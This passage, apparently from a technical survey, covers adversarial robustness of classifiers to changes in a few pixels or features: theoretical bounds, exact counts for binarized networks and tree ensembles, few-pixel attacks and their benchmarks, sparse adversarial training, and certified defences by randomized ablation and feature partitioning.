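√(n ln(1/μ) / 2) + √(n ln(1/(1 − μ')) / 2)

flips.

The square root comes from the spread of random strings. The number of 1s in such a string has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. The slowest-growing error region is a Hamming ball, and one that contains 1% of all strings has its edge 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Each allowed flip moves the edge up by one. After 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n, flips, the edge reaches the mean and the ball covers half of all strings. Another 1.17√n flips expand it to 99%. For a string of a million bits, growing from 1% to half takes about 1,170 flips, or about 0.12% of the bits.

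This theorem concerns wrong outputs, whereas r(x) is the minimum number of flips that changes the output. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, so no number of flips can lead to an error. Its r(x) can still be 1, because one flip may change the correct answer along with the output. The two definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the allowed changes never alter the correct label.

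The count and the distance to an error differ sharply in the Find-S experiment. When the true rule involved 20 bits, the learned rule had an average count of about 50, but the average distance to an error was only about 10. A random string has about ten 0s among the 20 relevant bits. Switching them to 1 changes the correct label to 1, but the learned rule still outputs 0. The high count was therefore partly due to the classifier's output staying the same when the correct label changed.

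The proof works for any set of inputs, so it also applies to r(x) if we replace the error region with the set of inputs that get the rarer label. If that label covers 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs have a count of at most 1.52√n.

### Why real data may escape the bound

Diochnos and colleagues note that their bounds, like the others proved by then, apply only to specific distributions that don't include natural images. Uniformly random strings fill the whole space, so few of them can be far from any set of reasonable size. Real data may occupy a few small regions that are far apart. As an extreme case, suppose every submitted image is all white or all black. The majority vote on 256 pixels classifies both correctly, and changing its output takes 129 pixel flips for the white image and 128 for the black one, compared with an average of 6.90 over all possible images.

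The error region is also hard to define outside the real data. Nobody can say whether a pattern of random speckle is a 1 or a 2, so a digit recogniser has no meaningful error rate on uniformly random images, and the theorem can't be applied without one.

Minimum flip counts on real data can exceed the bound, but nothing guarantees that they do. Both networks that tell 1 from 2 have lower counts on test images than on random ones. Diochnos and colleagues also mention that the theory might apply to real data if a smooth function turns random bits into realistic images, because an attack on the bits could then become an attack on the images. But flipping a few bits could change many pixels, so this would not by itself give a low minimum flip count for the images.

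### Binarized networks around individual images

One way to avoid the problems with uniform averages is to compute the count only for real inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this in *BDD4BNN* (2021) for binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden outputs are all +1 or −1. They first tried to compile whole networks into decision diagrams. A network with 36 inputs took three hours and about 150 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. Shi and colleagues handled 256 inputs, probably because each first-layer neuron in their design depends on only nine pixels, rather than on all of them as in the binarized networks.

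For larger networks, the tool compiles only the inputs within a few flips of a chosen image and widens this range until it finds a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues ran it on ten test images from MNIST, one for each digit, after shrinking them for the smaller networks and converting them to two colours. For the images that each network classifies correctly, the results give these minimum flip counts:

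| Pixels | Network's accuracy | Images classified correctly | Minimum flip counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.1% | 4 of 10 | 1, 1, 3, 4 |
| 100 | 75.16% | 6 of 10 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 100 | 77.37% | 7 of 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| 784 | 88.23% | 9 of 10 | 1, and at least 7 for the other eight |

Ten images are too few to rank the networks, but they show how much the count varies between images for the same network. Even the most accurate network classifies the image of a 1 differently after a single flip. Its other counts are higher than those of the smaller networks, but this may be partly because its images have more pixels. One pixel out of 784 covers much less of a pen stroke than one out of 100, and seven flips change 0.9% of the larger image, while five change 5% of the smaller one.

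The diagrams also show the number of harmful changes at each distance. For the image of a 0, the least accurate network withstands every change to one or two pixels, but some changes to three pixels alter its label. There are 161,700 ways to choose three pixels out of 100, and so few of them change the label that they are hard to see in a bar chart of the results. Three random flips would therefore almost never succeed, although an attacker who knows the network could choose three that do.

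An earlier tool, NPAQ, estimates the number of harmful changes by approximate model counting, which avoids building a diagram. Zhang and colleagues configured it to give estimates within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time. Of its 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within that factor of the exact count. The exact method was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ on these problems.

### Random forests on tables of data

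Ji and Darwiche computed exact counts for random forests trained on 19 public datasets with 4 to 34 features. They used up to 100 test records from each dataset. The average counts ranged from 1.00 to 1.90. This table gives nine of the 19 results:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Accuracy | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 95.45% | 1.00 |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 96.60% | 1.00 |
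| ecoli | 7 | 50 | 87.76% | 1.00 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 68.75% | 1.88 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 80.90% | 1.90 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 100.00% | 1.41 |
| twonorm | 20 | 10 | 89.19% | 1.66 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 96.82% | 1.25 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 83.02% | 1.73 |

Since no count is below 1, the share of decisions that need two or more feature changes is at most the average minus 1. With an average of 1.25, at least three quarters of the decisions need only one change. On 15 of the 19 datasets the average is below 1.5, so one change is enough for more than half of the tested decisions.

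A count can't exceed the number of features, which leaves little room on a dataset with four. This is not the main reason for the low averages, though. The forest for ann-thyroid has 21 features to draw on and averages 1.25, while the one for appendicitis has seven and averages 1.88. (The appendicitis figure comes from only 16 test records, 11 of which the forest classified correctly.)

Ji and Darwiche also limited the trees to a depth of four, so each path tests at most four features, and changing at most four is enough to reach any leaf of a single tree. A forest has no such limit, but if many trees test the same feature near the top, changing it can switch many votes at once. All 19 forests had the same depth limit, so the results don't show how deeper trees would affect the count.

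The treatment of numeric features matters more when interpreting these averages. The trees' thresholds divide each numeric feature into intervals, and a single change can move a feature from its lowest interval to its highest. A pixel in a black-and-white image can change to only one other value, so an average of 1.25 on tabular data is not directly comparable with an average of 4.47 on binary images. A decision with a count of 1 might change after a tiny measurement error in one feature, or only if that feature took a value that no real record contains.

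The list of shortest changes, with their new values, helps to distinguish these cases. On 17 of the 19 datasets, Ji and Darwiche needed fewer than ten conditions on average to describe all the shortest changes for a decision. Compiling the forest took four seconds per class for iris but 53 minutes per class for wine-recog, whose forest has only 25 trees.

### Boosted trees and the side effects of hardening

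Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared two tree ensembles with other kinds of model trained to tell 2 from 6 in 784-pixel greyscale MNIST images. The ensembles were a random forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22 and a set of 1,000 boosted trees, which are trained one at a time, each to reduce the errors of the sum of the earlier trees. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, an integer-programming solver found the smallest change that altered each ensemble's output, measured by the number of changed pixels and by L1, L2 and L∞ distance.

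The two ensembles were among the most accurate models, with error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, but by all four measures they were the easiest to fool. The forest was easy to fool even though its trees were deep, so a depth limit of four can't fully explain low counts in forests.

The solver also found exact minimums for logistic regression and for a model that combines 60 linear classifiers. For the neural network and for a support vector machine, which compares an image with stored examples, Kantchelian and colleagues used a search that gave only upper bounds. The neural network's results were very similar to the exact minimums for the combined linear classifiers, so the trees' low ranking doesn't depend on the upper bounds.

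Two versions of logistic regression had the same error rate of 1.5%, but the one trained with a penalty that concentrates the weight on a few pixels was clearly easier to fool than the one trained with a penalty that spreads the weight out. The greedy rule for linear classifiers predicts this difference when robustness is measured by the number of pixels changed.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to raise the count of the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image, choosing changes that pushed the current model towards the wrong label. They added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. In 1,000 rounds, the procedure generated more than 11 million images. The trees had to be deeper, with six levels instead of four, but the error rate fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%.

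Measured by the number of changed pixels, the hardened model went from one of the easiest to fool to apparently the hardest, ahead of the support vector machine. Both models' scores are upper bounds, so the true counts may be lower. The solver that had found exact counts for the original trees had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest change it had found within an hour.

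The hardened model was easier to fool than the original by L1, L2 and L∞ distance. The reason may be the same as for the linear classifier Q, which has a high count but is vulnerable to tiny changes in every feature. Training against changes to a few pixels may have spread the boosted trees' decision over many pixels, leaving it exposed to small changes in all of them.

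## Few-pixel attacks on image classifiers

Exact methods can't handle the large networks that classify colour photographs, so researchers use attacks to find upper bounds on the minimum flip count. Most tests use CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in all), or ImageNet, whose photographs researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 (50,176).

A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so researchers can count either changed pixels or changed numbers. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel as changed if any of its three numbers changes. A single change can then turn a black pixel white, which moves all three numbers across their full range. Other researchers count each number separately, which gives a CIFAR-10 image 3,072 features. A change to 12 numbers can affect from 4 to 12 pixels, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

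### Searching for a flip

There are about 5 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their colours, so an attack can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes few-pixel attacks as local searches. The search starts with a set of changed pixels and their new colours, then repeatedly proposes a modified set and applies a rule to decide whether to move to it. Attacks usually measure progress by the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero.

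A search that fails to change the classifier's prediction may have tried the wrong pixels, or the right pixels in the wrong colours, so the robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, one of two early attacks that made few-pixel changes well known. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects each class score, sets the two pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class to an extreme value, and repeats. On handwritten digits, it reached the chosen class 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

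The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai published in 2019, needs only the network's output probabilities. It keeps a population of candidate changes, each consisting of a position and a colour, and repeatedly combines them and keeps the better ones. On networks with no special training against attacks, changing one pixel moved 67.97% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of the ImageNet images to at least one other class. For those images, the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the classification is therefore 1.

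### Searching for the smallest count

Many later attacks use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes when each number in the image changes slightly. A count of changed features has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation, in which a change of size δ contributes

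δ² / (δ² + 0.001)

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack lowers this sum while pushing the image towards a wrong label.

This alone would leave many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the true count. σ-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero after every step. It raises the threshold while the label is wrong, to remove more changes, and lowers it while the label is right. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, prefer to leave tiny changes in and measure sparsity by how unevenly the total change is spread over the pixels, arguing that nobody can see the tiny changes.

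Cinà and colleagues count single colour values, not pixels. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 values, while six other attacks changed medians of 16, 24, 26, 63, 90 and 3,072. Each median is an upper bound on the number of changes needed, so the lowest is the best estimate and the others mostly reflect less effective searches. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison, σ-zero's highest median was 32, for a network trained against L1 changes.

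The medians include images that the network already misclassifies, which count as 0. On ImageNet, one network trained against L∞ changes had a median of 3, while an ordinary network had a median of 5. Extra zeros may explain part of this gap, because training against attacks usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Deciding which moves to accept

Most few-pixel studies report robust accuracy at a fixed budget of k pixels. Zhong and Liu built sparse-AutoAttack to measure this. It runs three searches and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of their own Sparse-PGD, which uses the gradient to update which pixels it changes and their colours, and keeps every update. The third, Sparse-RS, doesn't use the gradient. It swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen ones, sets each colour value of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random, and keeps the result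 only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label.

Following the gradient is risky because it describes small changes, whereas a pixel change can be as large as the range allows. If a colour value is 0.4 and its gradient is −2, raising it to 1 would lower the margin by 1.2 only if the gradient stayed constant. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares such predictions with the actual changes in margin. On one ImageNet network, the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted decreases were expected to lower the margin by an average of 0.074 each, but changing them raised it by 0.020.

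A calculation from the same study shows why the acceptance rule matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, an attack may change 20, and the label flips once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels help, an attack that accepts every move succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and accepts only improvements needs about 300 steps.

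The study's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose moves but accepts them only if they work. It starts with k random pixels in random colours. At each step it removes some of them and adds others, favouring pixels with a high gradient-based ranking without always taking the top ones. It relies on the ranking more for removals than for additions, because the predictions for removals are often much more accurate. It sets each new colour value to 0 or 1 according to the gradient. The search doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a move.

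The study tested GRS in 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, with 10,000 steps per image. In 17 of them, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, while using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. The advantage was statistically significant in eight. The acceptance rule contributed most to GRS's strength. Making GRS accept every move increased the share of images that withstood the attack by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

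σ-zero did much worse here. It left 19% to 37% of images unbroken on nine networks where sparse-AutoAttack left 5% to 14%. Yet Cinà and colleagues had found σ-zero stronger than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. They used 1,000 steps for σ-zero and counted colour values, while the GRS study used 10,000 steps and counted pixels. An attack that minimises changed values has no reason to put three of them in the same pixel, so the change in unit puts σ-zero at a disadvantage.

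### How far the distances disagree

Those nine CIFAR-10 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attacks. These nine were trained against L∞ or L2 changes. The table lists each network by its paper's first author. The fourth column gives the leaderboard's robust accuracy, rounded, for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 or L2 changes of up to 0.5. The last column gives the accuracy after GRS changed up to 20 pixels, about 2% of the image.

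| Network | Trained against | Unaltered images | L∞ or L2 attack | 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | L∞ | 87.4% | 59% | 4.6% |
| Sehwag | L∞ | 84.6% | 56% | 5.0% |
| Cui | L∞ | 92.2% | 68% | 3.4% |
| Wang | L∞ | 92.4% | 67% | 3.1% |
| Debenedetti | L∞ | 90.1% | 56% | 8.5% |
| Rade | L2 | 90.6% | 76% | 7.9% |
| Sehwag | L2 | 89.8% | 74% | 6.4% |
| Wang | L2 | 95.2% | 84% | 7.5% |
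| Rebuffi | L2 | 91.8% | 79% | 11.8% |

Every network that withstands most L∞ or L2 attacks fails on nearly all images when an attack changes 20 pixels. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in L∞ and 1.73 in L2, which exceeds the budgets used in training, so the training never includes anything like it.

The networks also rank differently under the pixel attack. The L∞ networks of Cui and Wang beat Sehwag's by more than ten points under L∞ attack but have no advantage under the pixel attack. Their slightly lower scores in the last column don't mean much, since Zhong and Liu found accuracies between 5.9% and 6.7% for all three when they ran sparse-AutoAttack on the full test set. Among the L2 networks, Wang's is the most robust under L2 attack, but Rebuffi's keeps more of its accuracy when 20 pixels change. Rebuffi's also did better under sparse-AutoAttack, with 14.1% accuracy compared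 with 10.2% for Wang's.

Training against L∞ or L2 changes does help when the budget is smaller. This table from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives accuracy at several pixel budgets, measured with an earlier version of GRS:

| Training | 5 pixels | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Against L∞ (Gowal) | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
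| Against L2 (Sehwag) | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Against sparse changes (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

With a budget of five pixels, the L2 network looks closer to the network trained against sparse changes than to the ordinary one, but with 20 pixels it has lost nearly all of its advantage. Testing at only one of these budgets would therefore make L2 training seem to provide either most of the benefit of sparse training or hardly any benefit, depending on the budget.

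High L0 robustness doesn't imply high L∞ robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 models separately under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The top seven under L0 and the top seven under L∞ share no models, but five of the L0 models are also on both the L1 and L2 lists. The model ranked fourth under L0 scores 56.8 there but only 10.3 under L∞, where the leader scores 87.7.

### How much the estimate depends on the attack

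The same GRS study includes two networks, sAT and sTRADES, trained against sparse changes with Zhong and Liu's methods. When GRS may change 20 pixels, they still classify 34.8% and 58.0% of the test images correctly, far more than any network in the first table. Testing with a single attack can greatly overstate robustness. On sTRADES, the two versions of Sparse-PGD left 84.0% and 80.5% of images correctly classified, Sparse-RS left 61.4%, and GRS left 58.0%, so using only the first version of Sparse-PGD would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by 26 points.

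Sparse-PGD does badly here because both networks were trained against it. Such training can make the gradient misleading without removing the pixel changes that fool the network, a problem known as gradient masking. On these two networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse ones to change than the rest.

Even 58.0% is probably well above the true figure. Zhong and Liu also attacked their sTRADES network by changing only pixels within two 3 by 3 blocks. The blocks contain at most 18 pixels in total, so a 20-pixel attack could make the same changes. The block attack left 46.7% of images correctly classified, while sparse-AutoAttack, which could change any 20 pixels, left 61.7%. The block attack probably did better because it had only about 400,000 possible placements to search. Changing a single 5 by 5 block lowered accuracy to 26.7%, so the network's accuracy when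 any 25 pixels can be changed is at most 26.7%.

### ImageNet

Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked one ordinary network and four trained to resist L∞ changes, using 1,000 images. The table also includes RobustBench's rounded figures for unaltered images and for L∞ changes of up to 4/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | L∞ attack | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
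|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77% | 0% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Salman, ResNet-18 | 53% | 25% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Salman, ResNet-50 | 64% | 35% | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Wong, ResNet-50 | 56% | 26% | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | 72% | 42% | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

The L∞ attack fools the ordinary network on every image, but under a 20-pixel attack that network is about as accurate as Wong's and more accurate than Salman's smaller network, a ResNet-18. This is partly because the ordinary network classifies more images correctly without an attack. Of the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, about 22% are still classified correctly after the 20-pixel attack for the ordinary network, 20% for Salman's ResNet-18 and 30% for Wong's network.

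XCiT-S12 kept the most accuracy at every budget. It is a transformer, a design that lets distant parts of the image influence each other directly, whereas the other four are convolutional networks, which build up from small patches. Debenedetti's CIFAR-10 network has the same design and also kept the most accuracy among the five trained against L∞ changes. Both networks come from one group, so it is unclear how much of their robustness comes from the design and how much from the training method.

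These figures are also upper bounds. If an image counts as broken when either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack breaks it, the 20-pixel accuracy of Salman's ResNet-50 falls from 20.3% to 16.9%, and that of XCiT-S12 from 44.6% to 42.9%.

### Training against sparse changes

To produce sAT, Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of Sparse-PGD on each batch of training images and trained the network on the altered images. For sTRADES, they also trained on the original images and penalized differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered versions of each image. sTRADES has an accuracy of 89.8% on unaltered images, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network.

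The training budget had to be much larger than the test budget. Accuracy at 20 pixels was 34.0% after training on 20-pixel changes, 61.7% after training on 120-pixel changes, and 55.5% after training on 200-pixel changes. The quality of the attack used in training also mattered. A network trained in the same way with an older attack, PGD0, kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD0 but only 4.5% against sparse-AutoAttack.

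Running 20 attack steps for every batch is slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, and the sAT method failed. One resulting network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but none of those altered by sparse-AutoAttack. It had learned to handle the particular changes that the weak one-step attack makes. Making those changes smaller didn't cause it to misclassify the images either, which suggests that the one-step attack was altering the wrong pixels, not just giving them the wrong colours.

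Zhong and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to how abruptly the training objective changes as the network's weights change. Under few-pixel attacks, a slight adjustment of the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful. They found the objective less smooth than under L1, L2 or L∞ attacks, even when the few-pixel attack could change only one pixel.

Their remedy smooths the objective by balancing altered against unaltered images and replacing some of the all-or-nothing labels with probabilities from the network's own predictions. With added random noise, one-step training reached 63.0% accuracy at 20 pixels in 50 minutes, compared with 61.7% in five and a half hours for sTRADES. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 82.5% compared with 89.8%. Adding the same techniques to sTRADES raised its 20-pixel accuracy by 3.8 points, to 65.5%, but lowered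 its accuracy on unaltered images by 7.6 points, to 82.2%.

The robustness of sAT doesn't always come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT classified 86.2% of unaltered images correctly, against 83.0% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy was 61.2% when attacks changed 200 pixels. These figures come from only 500 images.

### Training against several distances at once

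A network that resists one type of attack may fail against another, so some researchers train networks against several types at once. They usually report union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every type of attack tested. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging type.

Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack tested, can be much lower than accuracy under a single attack, because different attacks break different images. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains a network that routes each image to specialised sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network reached 28.40% accuracy under L1 attack but a union accuracy of 18.23% over L1, L2 and L∞. About one image in ten therefore withstood the L1 attack but failed under L2 or L∞. Two earlier methods had lower union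 accuracies, of 15.86% and 15.21%.

Testing under one distance hides such failures. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several distances. Their average robustness was 12.3 points lower than under L∞ alone, and their robustness under the worst distance was 23.5 points lower. The models trained against L∞ were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

Both *S2O* and *Robust CurveMoE* leave out L0 and include L1, the closest of the standard distances to a count of changed pixels. L1 is only a partial substitute for L0. A common L1 training budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, and turning a black pixel white uses 3, so the budget allows four such changes. Zhong and Liu tested two networks trained at this budget against sparse-AutoAttack. The networks' accuracy was 45.9% and 43.2% when 10 pixels changed, about the same as the best L2-trained networks, and about 17% when 20 pixels changed.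 Under the same attack, sTRADES kept 61.7% accuracy at 20 pixels.

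## Guaranteed lower bounds on the count

A certificate proves a lower bound on r(x) that no attack can break, whereas better attacks can lower the upper bounds. Some researchers build classifiers whose structure makes a lower bound easy to prove, and this works even for ImageNet photographs. Others check every possible change to the input of an ordinary network, which so far works only for small networks and changes to a few pixels.

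### Voting over copies that keep a few pixels

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a classifier that makes many copies of the input image, keeps k random pixels in each copy, and replaces the rest with a symbol that means "no information". A neural network trained on such copies labels each one, and the classifier outputs the most common label.

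Suppose an attacker changes ρ of the d pixels. If a copy keeps none of the changed pixels, it is identical to the copy that the same selection would have produced from the original image, so the network gives it the same label. There are C(d, k) ways to select k pixels, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid all the changed ones. The share of copies that contain at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

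At worst, the network switches its label on all of these copies. If it gave a label to a share p of the copies before the attack, it still gives that label to at least p − Δ of them afterwards. If p − Δ is above one half, the label keeps its majority however the attacker changes the ρ pixels.

For a handwritten digit from MNIST with d = 784, k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is about 0.378. If more than 87.8% of the copies receive the same label, changing eight pixels can't overturn it, so r(x) is at least 9. The proof makes no assumption about the network that labels the copies, so the method works for networks of any size.

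The formula also limits how large a certificate can be. With k = 45, Δ is 0.480 for 11 changed pixels and 0.511 for 12, so no image can have a certificate above 11 pixels, even if all its copies get the same label. Keeping fewer pixels raises this ceiling but makes the copies harder to classify. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels gave an accuracy of 98.8% and a median certificate of 4 pixels, while keeping only five gave an accuracy of 32%. Levine and Feizi's best medians were:

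| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

These medians include misclassified images, ranked below all others, which lowers the ImageNet figure. Among correctly classified ImageNet images, the median certificate is 33 pixels. With 1,000 kept pixels, the largest certificate the method can give is 34 pixels, so most of these images have certificates at or near the maximum.

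### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Researchers use the term "smoothing" for this kind of voting over randomised copies. The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, which is called the smoothed classifier. When the network inside it classifies the complete image on its own, changing a single pixel may still change the label.

The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence. There are more than 10^73 ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, so nobody can compute p exactly. Levine and Feizi label 10,000 random copies and calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with 95% confidence. For any one image, the certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being too large. The classifier's output is also an estimate, because it labels a new image by sampling copies of it, and it abstains if the leading labels are too close to separate. Drawing more copies makes both kinds of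 error rarer, but each copy requires another run of the network.

A better proof would not give much larger certificates. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that its bound for the winning label is the best possible without assumptions about the network. For any larger number of changed pixels, there is some network that would produce the same vote shares on the original image, but for which the winning label would lose or tie the vote on an altered one. This bound is never smaller than Levine and Feizi's, but the difference is negligible on real images.

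Better estimates of the vote shares help more. Levine and Feizi assume that the runner-up could have won every vote the leading label didn't. Jia and colleagues estimate the runner-up's share separately and require the leader to be ahead by more than 2Δ. With 100,000 copies per image, this raises the share of images certified as correct under any five-pixel change from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Their method can also certify the weaker claim that the correct label stays among the top three, which holds at five pixels for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images.

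### Random values instead of missing ones

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, add noise instead of removing pixels. Each feature keeps its value with probability α and otherwise takes one of its other possible values at random. Any noisy copy could have come from either the original or the altered input, though usually with different probabilities. The argument about copies that avoid the changed pixels no longer works, because it is impossible to tell from a copy which values were kept.

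Lee and colleagues instead look for the least robust classifier that would give the label to a share p of the original input's copies. They rank all possible copies by the ratio of their probability under the original input to their probability under the altered one. The least robust classifier gives the label to the copies with the highest ratio first, since the altered input is least likely to produce these relative to the original, and continues down the list until it reaches the share p. If even this classifier gives the label to more than half of the altered input's copies, the certificate holds.

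Suppose an attacker flips one binary feature from 1 to 0, α is 0.8 and p is 0.9. The other features behave identically for both inputs, so only this one matters. It equals 1 in 80% of the original's copies and in 20% of the altered input's copies. The least robust classifier gives the label to all copies with a 1, which covers 80% of the original's copies. To reach 90%, it must also give the label to half of the copies with a 0. That half makes up 40% of the altered input's copies, so the label gets 20% + 40% = 60% of them and keeps its majority. In this example, any p above 0.875 is enough.

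This method has no fixed ceiling like the one for ablation, since a label with a large enough share can be certified against changes to almost all the features. In practice, its certificates are smaller. The median reported by Lee and colleagues is 4 pixels on MNIST and one colour value, or a third of a pixel, on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to noisy copies keeping less information about the original. In an ImageNet-sized example where both methods keep about a tenth of the values, they calculate that an ablated copy retains about 116,000 bits and a noisy one about 51,000. The thresholds for noisy copies also take longer to compute. For ImageNet, each combination of noise level and number of changes took about four days, although the results can be reused for any image of that size.

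An L2 certificate also gives a lower bound on the count, though often a loose one. Jia and colleagues converted L2 certificates based on Gaussian noise into such bounds. On CIFAR-10, the best one certified 11.8% of images against a change to a single pixel, compared with 74.6% for ablation.

### Dividing the features among many models

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid random sampling altogether. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), they divide the features into separate groups and train one small model on each group. The models vote, and changing a feature can affect only the model that uses it. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two, so the certificate is half the gap, rounded down. If the winner has 70 votes and the runner-up has 30, no change to 20 features can make the runner-up win. (A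 tie at 50 goes to whichever label comes first in a fixed order, which can lower the certificate by one.)

This guarantee is certain, not just probable, and it also covers changes to the training data. For example, a faulty sensor in a network may corrupt the same feature in every training and test record, but this counts as only one changed feature because it affects only one model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the method, which they call feature partition aggregation, with Jia and colleagues' version of ablation. Two of their datasets consist of images. The other two are tables, for predicting temperatures and house prices, where a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C or 15% of the true value. Each cell gives the result for ablation first and for the partition second:

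| Data | Median certificate | Accuracy | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10, 13 | 64.7%, 62.4% | 5.4 s, 0.007 s |
| MNIST | 10, 12 | 93.1%, 87.2% | 0.68 s, 0.003 s |
| Temperatures | 1, 4 | 75.2%, 76.1% | 0.31 s, 0.0001 s |
| House prices | 1, 3 | 67.2%, 65.5% | 0.38 s, 0.0004 s |

Ablation's median certificate on CIFAR-10 is higher here than Levine and Feizi's 7, partly because the copies keep only 15 pixels, which also explains the lower accuracy. With fewer models, the partition also has a median certificate of 10 on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy is 75.0%, about ten points above ablation's. For the image results, the partition uses a second round of voting in which each model chooses between the two leading labels, so models that first voted for other labels still affect the outcome.

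The partition for CIFAR-10 has 115 models, so each uses about nine pixels. Spreading each model's pixels evenly over the image, rather than choosing them at random, increased the share of images certified by up to 15.6 percentage points, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. However the features are divided, the models can't use relationships between features in different groups. For example, if the label depends on whether two features agree and they are in different groups, no model can learn the rule. The method works best when many separate groups of features each contain enough information to predict the label.

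### Checking ordinary networks exactly

None of these methods can certify a network already trained in the usual way. Checking such a network directly means ruling out an attack on every set of pixels of a given size, and a 784-pixel image has about 16 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five.

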